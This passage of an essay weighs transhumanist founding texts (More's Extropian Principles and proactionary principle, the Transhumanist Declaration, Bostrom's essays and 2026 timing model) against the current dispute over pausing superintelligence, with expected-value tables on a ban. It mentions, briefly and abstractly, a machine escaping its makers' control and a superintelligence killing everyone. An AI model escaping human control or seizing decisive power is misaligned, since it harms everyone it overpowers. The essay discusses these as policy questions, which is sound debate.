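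A pause could have this effect because a ban would stop law-abiding companies first and leave development to a government that could hide its research or ignore the treaty. That government might then build a superintelligence with nothing nearly as capable to oppose it. Miller would prefer to spread power widely and preserve human institutions while AI develops. This resembles the e/acc argument that many competing systems are safer than one central authority, but Miller considers the risk much graver than Verdon does.

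The argument therefore depends partly on whether people could keep anything of their own in a world of many superintelligences. Miller and Yudkowsky discussed seL4, an operating system core whose developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. They also discussed Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Such an attack can defeat even a provably correct program, because the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Miller's hopes depend on security that holds against opponents far better than people at finding such gaps. Yudkowsky's treaty would also be hard to sustain, because governments would have to keep one another from cheating for decades.

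### Who may define transhumanism

In these exchanges, early transhumanists and their associates share many of the same hopes but reach different conclusions, which makes it harder to settle who inherits transhumanism by asking a founder. Even so, More has tried to protect the meaning of the word. He published a piece in his newsletter called "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", directed at the journalist Matt Taibbi and Aaron Kheriaty, and has been writing a series of essays on "True Transhumanism".

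In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, the scholar Alexander Thomas describes transhumanism as "a distinctly schismatic discourse" that keeps producing new varieties. More defends an "essentialist" version with a fixed core of beliefs. Thomas calls this futile because more influential thinkers, such as Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, contradict its central tenets.

The history supports much of this. Thomas traces part of More's thinking to F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In 1973 Esfandiary proposed an "up-wing" politics that would replace left and right and accept no human predicament as permanent. Decades earlier, the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal anticipated many concerns of modern transhumanists. Since transhumanism has socialists among its ancestors, a belief in free markets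 can't be essential to it. This weakens any accelerationist claim that rests on economics, at least where the inheritance is transhumanism as a whole.

Extropianism is narrower than transhumanism, and More has a better claim to define it because he wrote its principles. But he dropped "spontaneous order" as a separate principle in 1998, so anyone who appeals to his authority still has to choose between his 1997 and 1998 positions.

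Thomas doesn't follow his own advice consistently. He calls e/acc "pseudo-transhumanist", which implies that there is a true transhumanism. If the term is as broad as he says, it should include e/acc as well as Yudkowsky.

Max More knows what he meant in 1990, and his memory is good evidence of what the early Extropians hoped for. But he has no special knowledge of whether a black-box superintelligence would kill everyone, which is the question that now divides him from Yudkowsky. He, Vita-More and Prisco also take sides in the present argument, so what they now say about the spirit of the 1990s needs checking against what people wrote then.

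### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place AI safety advocates and accelerationists in one family, though the participants see themselves as two camps. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect and usually want the Singularity. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermists hold that an action's effect on the distant future is one of the most important things about it. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, share many of their founders, and together helped start the race to build artificial general intelligence.

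Torres applied the idea to e/acc in Truthdig, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Torres treated the conflict between "doomers" and accelerationists as a family dispute. On a map of ideologies five feet square, Torres wrote, accelerationism and the longtermist part of effective altruism would lie "about an inch apart". Both would be some three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

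Torres supports the comparison with quotations. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. The founders of e/acc also want a growing population that spreads through space, and both camps dread a universe without consciousness. Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, proposed an extra level for the Kardashev scale, for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe.

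Torres treats the difference over regulation as an exception that longtermists make for a few dangerous technologies. For example, when somebody asked online whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the usual name for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, likewise described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI.

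Shear made the comparison more sharply in an interview that Business Insider reported and Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) reproduced. "EA [effective altruism] and e/acc are mostly the same people," he said, and they differ only in a value judgement about whether it would be a problem if humanity got "wiped out". Shear called himself a doomer, so this was criticism from an insider.

Torres and Shear agree that the two camps are close but disagree about what still divides them. Torres says the most significant difference is factual, because accelerationists think the risk from AI is tiny, while Shear says the only difference is one of values. New evidence about the danger could reconcile the two sides if Torres is right, but not if Shear is. Shear's account would also make the gap very wide, because people who joined a movement in the hope of living forever would care a great deal about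 human extinction.

Shear's version fits some of what Verdon has written about non-biological successors, but it is a poor description of Andreessen, who says AI won't destroy the world.

### The reply to Torres

Brennan accepts part of the argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people don't. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars.

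Brennan compares this to American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what they share, but knowing it would not help the peasant decide whom to vote for. Torres's map has the same limitation, because two people with nearly identical hopes for the year 3000 can completely disagree about whether to shut down a data centre tomorrow.

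Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who accept one of these ideas as though they accepted all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without any interest in transhumanism. Many people also refuse to follow an argument to its strangest conclusion, which members of the community call "getting off the crazy train". One person accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that a larger population is better. Another works on preventing pandemics and donates a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan adds that many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

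Torres had already conceded some of this in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023). Sirius asked about the liberals and leftists he had met as editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*. Torres agreed that they existed, and said that the term was meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects of that", which had become the most influential. Torres also accepted that almost nobody applies the term to themselves, though Sirius mentioned Andreessen as an exception.

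That concession limits the label's use as evidence. If Gebru and Torres chose the worst and most influential ideas in a tradition, their list may help explain what powerful people in Silicon Valley believe, but learning what a typical safety advocate or accelerationist believes would require asking a representative sample of them. It matters less that people don't use the label for themselves, since most supporters of liberal democracy rarely call themselves that either.

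### How far the critics' evidence reaches

The critics have a strong case for continuity of people only in the camp of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. For e/acc, Torres's only evidence is Prisco's essay and the name of Verdon's company. Shear's claim that the camps are "mostly the same people" would strengthen the case for e/acc if it were literally true, but he gave no count and may have meant only that they are the same sort of people.

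Which side has the better doctrinal claim depends on how Extropianism is defined. Torres defines it as a libertarian transhumanism that favours free-market solutions to every problem, and calls e/acc an updated version centred on AI. By that definition Verdon is an obvious heir, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to close data centres, is a doubtful one. Brennan defines it as the belief that people should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, a description Yudkowsky easily fits. Torres and Brennan agree about little else, but both show how much a claimant gains by choosing which of More's principles to count.

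The critics' best evidence is that both camps share a purpose, which is to create an enormous civilisation full of conscious minds. But Torres and Sirius also give a reason to doubt that this was the early transhumanists' main hope. Sirius recalled that in his years at *h+*, from 2007 to 2010, people mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements. He didn't remember anyone proposing to sacrifice the living for imaginary future people. Torres agreed, and thought transhumanists had at first connected the posthuman future with "their own fate as individuals". Torres said that in the 2000s people in this community grew more aware of how large the future could be and shifted their moral emphasis towards it.

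Two people's memories aren't enough to date such a change precisely. Yudkowsky's 1998 post already put the Singularity above personal survival, but he was arguing against hopes he expected his readers to hold, which suggests that Torres is right about what most of them wanted. Both camps may therefore have taken the vision of a vast future, which leads Torres to place them so close together, from a later stage of transhumanism, after some of its leading thinkers had begun to care less about whether they would live to see that future.

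## What the founding texts say about risk and freedom

More, Bostrom and other early transhumanists wrote about danger and freedom long before today's language models existed. Their most important documents are More's Extropian Principles, the Transhumanist Declaration, More's proactionary principle and Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values". Accelerationists and safety advocates can both find something to quote in each of them. Most of these texts were also revised, sometimes heavily, so it matters which version someone quotes.

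### The Extropian Principles

More wrote the Extropian Principles to set out the attitudes shared by people who called themselves Extropians, and he revised them for over a decade. In the 1998 version, he explains that he deliberately specified no technologies or conclusions. He adds that no person, book or single principle can be the standard of truth, so anyone who tries to settle the argument about AI by quoting the principles is ignoring one of them.

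The passage most useful to both camps is in a paragraph on technology that barely changed between 1995 and 1998. More writes that extropians favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but will not stifle progress or "cringe before the unfamiliar". He concludes that they "therefore favor surging ahead". Safety advocates could quote only the first clause, and accelerationists only the last. The paragraph as a whole leans towards speed, but More compares surging ahead with stagnation and a return to primitive life, and doesn't consider people who want to go forward more slowly.

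He doesn't consider AI separately either. In the 1998 text, he lists artificial intelligence between electronic communications and neuroscience, as one of fifteen technologies he expected to transform people's lives.

More's revisions generally made the principles more cautious. In 1995 he attacked environmentalists who, in his view, hallucinated catastrophe and issued "irresponsible doomsday predictions". An accelerationist could use that phrase against Yudkowsky, but More removed it in 1998. He added a promise to steer "between complacence and recklessness" and a statement that Extropians do not pursue technological advance for its own sake. He also dropped a sentence from 1995 saying that "some of us" expected the Singularity.

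By 2003, More had moved further from the position later taken by the founders of e/acc, who ask people to follow a physical tendency of the universe. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) says that extropy is only a metaphor for whatever contributes to human flourishing, not a real entity or force.

In 1998, More wrote that Extropians are "radical in intent but cautious in approach", because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He was discussing social institutions and wanted reformers and planners to be cautious, although the line sounds like a motto for AI safety out of context. His argument is close to Hayek's, and it counts against a hastily designed AI treaty.

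More's principle of optimism is awkward for both camps. He asks Extropians to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and negativism", which is hard to reconcile with "Death with Dignity". But he also distinguishes optimism from the faith that an external force, such as God or the state, will solve people's problems. He thinks such faith makes people passive. An accelerationist who assumes that market competition will keep AI friendly comes close to the attitude he rejects.

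On freedom, More's early language is absolute. In both 1995 and 1998 he calls coercion "unacceptable", whether people justify it by the good of the whole or by the protection of the individual. The wording around this passage softened over time:

- In 1995, Extropians resist anyone who uses the "institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose a judgement about the safety of self-experimentation.
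- In 1998, they resist coercion of this kind from anybody, and More no longer mentions the state.
- In 2003, he rules out only the coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection".

If superintelligence would kill everyone, the 2003 exception could justify a law against building it, since the law would be a form of self-protection. Even the older versions don't clearly forbid such a law, because More was writing about people who experiment on themselves. Someone who takes an untested drug to improve her memory mainly risks her own health. Using More's sentence to defend a company that may be endangering everybody goes well beyond his subject.

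### The Transhumanist Declaration and Bostrom's conditions

Unlike More's principles, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) was meant to be a short statement that transhumanists of various kinds could accept. The group of 22 who wrote it included More, Vita-More, Bostrom, David Pearce and Tom Morrow, but not Yudkowsky. Other authors and organisations later modified the text, and the board of Humanity+ adopted the current version in March 2009. It has been influential enough that the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* describes it as one of the association's only two official position documents.

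In the early 2000s the World Transhumanist Association used a seven-point version of the Transhumanist Declaration that was less friendly to bans. The Declaration argued that people would have a better chance of benefiting from new technology if they were open to it than if they tried to prohibit it. It said it would be tragic to lose the benefits through fear and needless prohibitions, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology made intelligent life extinct. An accelerationist could quote the warning about prohibitions, and a safety advocate could quote the one about extinction.

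The 2009 version has eight points and no longer includes the general warning against prohibition. The third point describes "serious risks", some of which could destroy most or all of what people value, and adds that "not all change is progress". The fifth calls for making the reduction of existential risks an urgent, heavily funded priority. These points support the safety advocates' claim that their concern belongs to transhumanism.

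However, the fifth point gives reducing existential risk the same urgency as preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom. Someone who wants AI quickly because it might cure ageing can therefore cite it too. It doesn't specify which priority comes first when they conflict, as they do if the fastest route to a cure is also the most dangerous.

The warning about risk also refers specifically to the "misuse" of technology. The word fits a terrorist with an engineered virus better than Yudkowsky's greatest fear, a machine that escapes its makers' control. The sentence about existential risks is broad enough to cover both.

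The Transhumanist Declaration makes a narrow claim about liberty. It favours "wide personal choice" over techniques that people might use on themselves or in having children, such as memory drugs, life extension, cryonics and reproductive technology. The list doesn't include building a superintelligence, which isn't obviously a personal choice. The sixth point asks policymakers to respect individual rights while considering opportunities, risks and responsibilities to future generations. The Declaration doesn't mention markets, and it neither endorses nor rejects an international treaty.

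Bostrom gave a clearer ranking in "Transhumanist Values", an essay he published in 2003 and again in 2005 to explain the movement's ethics. He took its core value to be the opportunity to explore what posthuman life could be like, and set out three conditions for realising that value: global security, technological progress and wide access to the technology. By security he mainly meant avoiding existential risk. He treated it as the most basic of the three and non-negotiable, because nobody will ever explore posthuman life if humanity becomes extinct or permanently loses its potential.

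Bostrom made global security a condition of the transhumanist project in 2003, twenty years before the present dispute. He argued at greater length for putting safety before speed in "Astronomical Waste", published the same year. But technological progress is also one of his conditions, and he included machine intelligence among the things transhumanists should want people to develop. A temporary halt to AI development could satisfy his conditions if it made superintelligence safer, but a permanent halt could not.

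### The proactionary principle

More wrote the proactionary principle to replace the precautionary principle. It grew out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, which Vita-More chaired and which included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More complains that defenders of precaution imagine the worst a new technology could do while assuming that doing without it is harmless. He writes that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays.

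His own rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. He asks them to rely on science instead of public fear, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones. He also prefers compensation and repair to prohibition.

But More does allow restrictions. In 2004 he compared new technologies to flowers, and told readers to inspect them for infestation "and weed as necessary". More (2008), in *The Proactionary Principle*, gives the conditions in their most developed form:

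- The possible harm must have "both significant probability and severity".
- If the technology also has benefits, regulators should give the harm less weight to the extent that people could adapt to it.
- The restriction must be in proportion to the probable effects, and as narrow as it can be while still working.
- Decision-makers must set a trigger for looking at the decision again, soon enough to correct a mistake at a reasonable cost.

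Max More arrived at these conditions gradually. The 2004 draft of *The Proactionary Principle* has no provision for review. He added one in the July 2005 version, and he added the demand for narrowness after that. In November 2005 he told the Extropians' mailing list that the principle was now the centre of a book he was halfway through writing.

*The Proactionary Principle* (More 2005), the draft he posted that day, also contains rules for choosing among protective measures. Several of them count against acting on AI risk, since he gives priority to immediate threats over distant ones and to "known and proven" threats over hypothetical ones. But he also gives priority to irreversible harms over temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible. He doesn't explain what to do about a threat that is both hypothetical and irreversible. Extinction is bound to be both, because nobody can prove that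 something causes it until it is too late.

Max More's proactionary principle also differs less from the precautionary principle than their names suggest. More himself distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of the precautionary principle. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment, covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and under it governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. More also considers severity, irreversibility and cost. The main remaining disagreement is about uncertainty. Under the Rio version a government may act before the evidence is complete, while More wants whoever proposes a restriction to show first that the harm is reasonably likely.

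More wrote the principle for people who accept regulators as well as for those who want none. In a lecture on it, he advised that regulatory agencies, "if involved", should use it instead of the precautionary principle. He also counted pressure from investors as a kind of regulation.

### Quotation, authorship and resemblance

People may have cited a founding text in the present dispute, helped to write it, or merely said something similar. A similar statement is the weakest evidence of a connection, because two people can reach the same view independently or take it from the same books.

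| Text | For speed or liberty | For caution | Accelerationists | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropian Principles (1998) | "Surging ahead"; coercion "unacceptable" | "Careful and cautious development" | Resemblance: e/acc's founders share its distrust of central control, without acknowledging More | Resemblance: Yudkowsky and Soares also want people free to risk their own lives |
| Transhumanist Declaration (2009) | "Wide personal choice" about enhancement | Reducing existential risks is an urgent priority | Authorship: More, who is sympathetic to e/acc, helped to write the original | Authorship: Bostrom helped to write the original |
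| Proactionary principle (2004–2008) | The burden of proof is on those who would restrict | Restrictions are allowed against probable and severe harms | Citation: More applied it to AI in 2023. Resemblance: Andreessen also attacks the precautionary principle | Resemblance: Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the precautionary principle |
| "Transhumanist Values" (2003) | Technological progress is a condition | Global security is the overriding condition | Resemblance: Andreessen also regards progress as essential to a better life | Authorship: Bostrom wrote it |

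The clearest citation of the proactionary principle is More's own, in the June 2023 exchange on Wood's blog. He wrote that the principle starts with a presumption in favour of innovation, but helps people decide how much caution is reasonable and which institutions should exercise it. He added that the principle applies to every kind of AI risk, including human extinction.

More presented the opposing view selectively. In the essay Wood was answering, he wrote that regulations based on the precautionary principle block any innovation until someone proves it safe. That is true of the strongest version of the principle. In 2004 he had also described the weaker versions, though he found them all inadequate. Wood replied that regulation "needn't be like that", and the Rio version supports his point.

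In his manifesto, Andreessen lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and claims that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people learned to use fire. This is very close to More's argument about chlorine and X-rays. Andreessen could have taken it from More, but the resemblance doesn't prove that he did. The two men clearly read some of the same writers, which suggests a shared source. More's 1998 reading list includes Friedrich Hayek, Julian Simon, David Friedman, Kevin Kelly, Matt Ridley and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Andreessen's "patron saints" include the first five and John Galt, the hero of Rand's novel.

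On the safety side, Bostrom helped write two of the texts, which is further evidence that concern about existential risk has transhumanist origins, as his 2002 paper already suggests. We can infer much less from his role about Yudkowsky's policy. Bostrom wanted global security in 2003, but he did not propose bombing data centres to achieve it. A safety advocate who cites him in support of an enforced worldwide halt still has to argue that milder measures would fail.

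### Whether transhumanists must oppose state control

Most of the disagreement about the texts is about whether someone can ask governments to forbid a technology and remain a good transhumanist. The Extropians had thought about this since the beginning. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, wrote that transhumanists wanted to use powerful technologies to radically change the human condition, and that they were therefore "obligated to think about appropriate constraints" on how they pursued their goals. He proposed respect for spontaneous order as the constraint, and thought that even a splendid posthuman future should not be imposed by central plan.

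By 1995 he had developed this into a full political position. He described the free market as the embodiment of spontaneous order, and wrote that people were evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism "and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents. His main reason was that no group of experts can understand a whole economy, whereas prices combine what millions of people know. He also argued that progress depends on trying many things at once, and that a central authority tends to allow only one.

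The 1998 principle of open society kept much of this argument but dropped the hostility to democracy. Its condition that people must be free to leave gives Extropians their best objection to an AI treaty. Someone who dislikes California's rules can move to Texas, but nobody could move away from a worldwide ban enforced by the United States and China. Such a treaty would also concentrate the power to use force, and More opposed that concentration in the same passage.

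James Hughes, who calls himself a democratic transhumanist, rejects the assumption that the state is mainly a threat. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argues that democratic governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone. In his view, people who can't afford a treatment aren't free to use it, even if it is legal. In a 2007 essay on potentially apocalyptic threats, he proposed a global system of regulation to ensure that dangerous technologies were made and used safely. He wanted regulation as an alternative to giving these technologies up, so he is not an obvious ally of Yudkowsky, but he is an example of a committed transhumanist who wanted strong international controls.

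More himself implied that support for markets isn't essential to transhumanism, and the movement's socialist ancestors imply the same. In September 1998, while collecting comments on a draft of the new principles, he told a reader that he wanted to keep an explicit statement in favour of markets because it "clearly differentiates Extropianism from other brands of transhumanism". In his later essay for Humanity+, he likewise describes his principles as defining a specific form of transhumanism, although he thinks they include elements that every form shares.

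More still opposed coercion when he announced the move from spontaneous order to open society in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998). A month earlier, in September, he had wanted it to be "abundantly obvious" that Extropians did not pursue their goals through force or central control, and the final text contains much the same commitment. Extropians therefore have a strong reason to distrust a state that controls AI research, though other transhumanists may not.

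An Extropian could also accept a case for a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose most other restrictions on technology, and their position is consistent. A person can want governments to leave biotechnology, space and nuclear power much freer and still want them to ban one invention that might kill everybody, just as someone can support free trade and still want a ban on selling nerve gas.

More's standard of consent supports this case. He wanted a society in which people could try any idea "with the consent of those involved". If a company builds a superintelligence that might kill everyone, everyone is involved, and most have not agreed. They also have nowhere else to go. The objection that nobody could escape a treaty therefore applies equally to an uncontrolled superintelligence. Which is the greater violation depends on how likely the disaster is.

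Superintelligence might also concentrate power as much as any government. Asked on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether building it would give someone the power to control the world, Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, said that the details mattered, but that a machine as far above people as people are above ants would probably give its owner a decisive advantage. An Extropian who fears concentrated power has to weigh that possibility against the danger of giving a treaty organisation too much power.

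Enforcement is the difficult part. The nerve gas comparison works because governments can describe the weapon and regulate a fairly short list of chemicals. Superintelligence is harder to define in advance. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky warned that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. If so, inspectors would have to control a lot of ordinary computing to be sure of stopping the dangerous kind. Widening the controls makes it less convincing to call the treaty a single exception in an otherwise free society.

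More's arguments about knowledge also apply to an AI treaty, though less strongly than to economic planning, because an official needs far less information to forbid one activity than to run an economy. But the officials enforcing the treaty would have to keep deciding which chips, programs and experiments were dangerous as the technology changed. They could ban safe work or allow dangerous work. More also wanted laws to bind legislators and enforcers without exception. Yudkowsky similarly allows no exemption for governments or militaries, but his treaty would rely on a few powerful states to punish the rest, and it is unclear who would punish those powerful states.

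### A ban on superintelligence under More's own tests

The proactionary principle can be applied to a specific proposal, the ban that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the institute's own polling agreed with the call and 5% supported the status quo.

That poll has some weight under the 2008 version, because More wants decision-makers to consider everyone who might be affected. But it is not evidence of the danger itself, which he wants them to judge by science. He asks for somebody to argue the other side and for disinterested experts. Such experts are scarce on this subject, because many people who know the technology well work for companies that sell it or groups that campaign against it.

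The ban does well on severity because human extinction is as severe as a harm can be and nobody can adapt to it afterwards, so there is no reason to discount it. It also does fairly well on narrowness, because the signatories would leave most of today's AI alone. Yudkowsky's proposal to stop all large training runs is much broader, but he could reply that the narrower ban would not work if researchers can't tell where the threshold is. Max More allows only as much narrowness as is "consistent with being effective".

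The ban does less well on review, because the signatories set conditions for lifting it but no date for reconsidering it. The slowdown plan that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 fits More's rule better, because it has an end date of 2040, as Axios reported. A fixed review every three years would improve the ban without weakening it between reviews.

More would then ask about alternatives. According to Mindplex, participants in the January 2026 debate discussed a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. These would restrict freedom less than a ban and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, but they probably would not stop a machine much smarter than their designers.

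The remaining test is about probability, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of whatever people value, and that a ban would halve the chance of it. The ban would also do harm by delaying benefits, restricting freedom and possibly starting a war. (Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky would call his treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.) Suppose that this harm amounts to 2 units on a low estimate and 10 on a high one.

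| Chance of catastrophe without a ban | Expected loss avoided | If the ban costs 2 units | If the ban costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2 units | Not justified | Not justified |
| 10% | 5 units | Justified | Not justified |
| 95% | 47.5 units | Justified | Justified |

The two lower figures illustrate the methods that More and Wood discussed, multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for one disaster and adding up the probabilities of separate routes to disaster. The highest figure represents Yudkowsky's near certainty. With these assumptions, the ban becomes worthwhile above a 4% risk if its drawbacks are small and above 20% if they are large. Two people who agree completely about liberty and use the same rule will therefore reach opposite verdicts if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 50%.

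The result also depends on how well the ban works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, even a ban that sacrificed little would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were above 20%. If Mark Miller is right that a pause favours a single secretive developer, the ban could increase the risk, and a higher chance of catastrophe would then be a reason to oppose it.

More's principle is stricter than this calculation in requiring a "significant" probability as well as a severe harm, so a regulator can't justify a ban on an innovation by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss. But More doesn't define "significant". Most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and they might reasonably call the same chance of human extinction significant too, though someone comparing 1% with the risks of ordinary life might not.

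This vagueness matters because safety advocates would bear the burden of proof. They would have to show that the probability was high enough, and they have arguments and forecasts but no record of past superintelligences to measure. A regulator who required such a record could never pass a ban, however dangerous the technology was, while one who accepted informed estimates might pass it easily. More asks for explicit forecasting methods, which suggests that he would accept some estimates.

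He would also insist on treating natural risks the same way as technological ones. Ageing is a natural risk that almost certainly kills anyone who doesn't die of something else first. If superintelligence would bring a cure sooner, the harms of the ban include the deaths of people waiting for that cure, and two units may be far too few.

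## Whether delay betrays the fight against ageing and death

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 60 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, every year of delay would deprive roughly that many people of the chance of a much longer life. Transhumanists set out to save those people, so on this argument Yudkowsky breaks the movement's central promise by asking for a halt that could last thirty years.

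Max More argued in the January 2026 debate that delay betrays the fight against ageing and death. The argument fits his views better than those of e/acc's founders, who did not list defeating ageing among their goals.

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei insisted in a later essay that companies had to keep pushing AI capabilities forward. Amodei has since asked for a slower pace, which shows that someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still be willing to wait for them.

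The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the society should tolerate a much larger total risk, because extra years of healthy life may be worth a great deal even to people who gain little from more wealth.

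### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom had worked out the cost of delay more than twenty years earlier. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so some possible lives are lost for as long as nobody does. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own:

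- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A computer drawing on the resources of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.
- If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, which is about 10²⁹ a second.
- Readers who doubt that minds can run on computers can suppose instead that each star supports ten billion biological humans. The loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

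These figures make speed look more valuable than almost anything else a person could work for, because settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more lives than any charity could save.

Bostrom then reverses the conclusion, because a delay wastes only a tiny part of what is available. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if a civilisation could use the stars for only one billion, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total. A fall of one percentage point in the chance of ever starting would lose about as much on average. So Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Nobody today could cause a delay nearly that long. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, he writes, reducing existential risk is priority "number one, two, three and four".

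Writers can make Bostrom look like an accelerationist by quoting only the lives lost each second, or like a supporter of almost any delay by quoting only the ten million years. The second habit seems to be common. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use the phrase in arguments about the long-term future typically mean the loss if humanity never spreads through space, whereas Bostrom's subtitle refers to the cost of getting there late.

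Both selective readings leave out the last part of Bostrom's paper, which is about people already alive. The reversal relies on the impersonal view, which gives future lives equal weight even if they belong to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, so the loss of trillions of possible people doesn't count. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them. Bostrom thought this would be a very large disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease.

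But Bostrom also thought it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance to a breakthrough in life extension or AI within the lifetime of people then living. Someone who benefited might live for billions of subjective years, so even a small chance of this could outweigh everything else. For that to happen, humanity has to avoid extinction and the person has to stay alive until the technology arrives. Bostrom therefore concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He made a similar point in his 2014 book, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group.

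### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom tried to calculate that balance in 2026. He considers only people now alive and leaves out subjects he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a computer simulation. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too. He refuses to compare developing AI to Russian roulette, because a healthy person who declines to play is safe. He compares it instead to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, which the patient must decide whether and when to have.

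Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if the launch succeeds, because medicine would then hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, life expectancy is (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, so launching increases it for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

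The 97% figure has attracted attention, but it concerns whether to build superintelligence at all, a question few people are asking. Even Yudkowsky and Soares want somebody to build it eventually. The figure is also sensitive to how future years are valued. Bostrom's later calculations discount the future by 3% a year, so a year of life counts for slightly less the further away it is. That change alone lowers the limit in the same comparison to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much.

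In his second model, people choose the launch date. Until then, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. People should wait for as long as another year of research saves more expected life than that year's deaths take away. The table gives the best delay when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above it.

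| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

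Very fast and very slow research both shorten the best delay. Fast research finishes the job quickly, and slow research gives people little reason to wait. If research makes no progress at all, the simplest version of this model favours an immediate launch even at a risk of 95%. (A reader found an error in one cell of Bostrom's own table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, his formula gives a delay of about 31 years, not 14.)

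Launching on the best date can still be extremely dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, if the risk of immediate death starts at 50%, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21%. On those assumptions, the life that people now alive would have if they survived is worth a one-in-five chance of immediate death.

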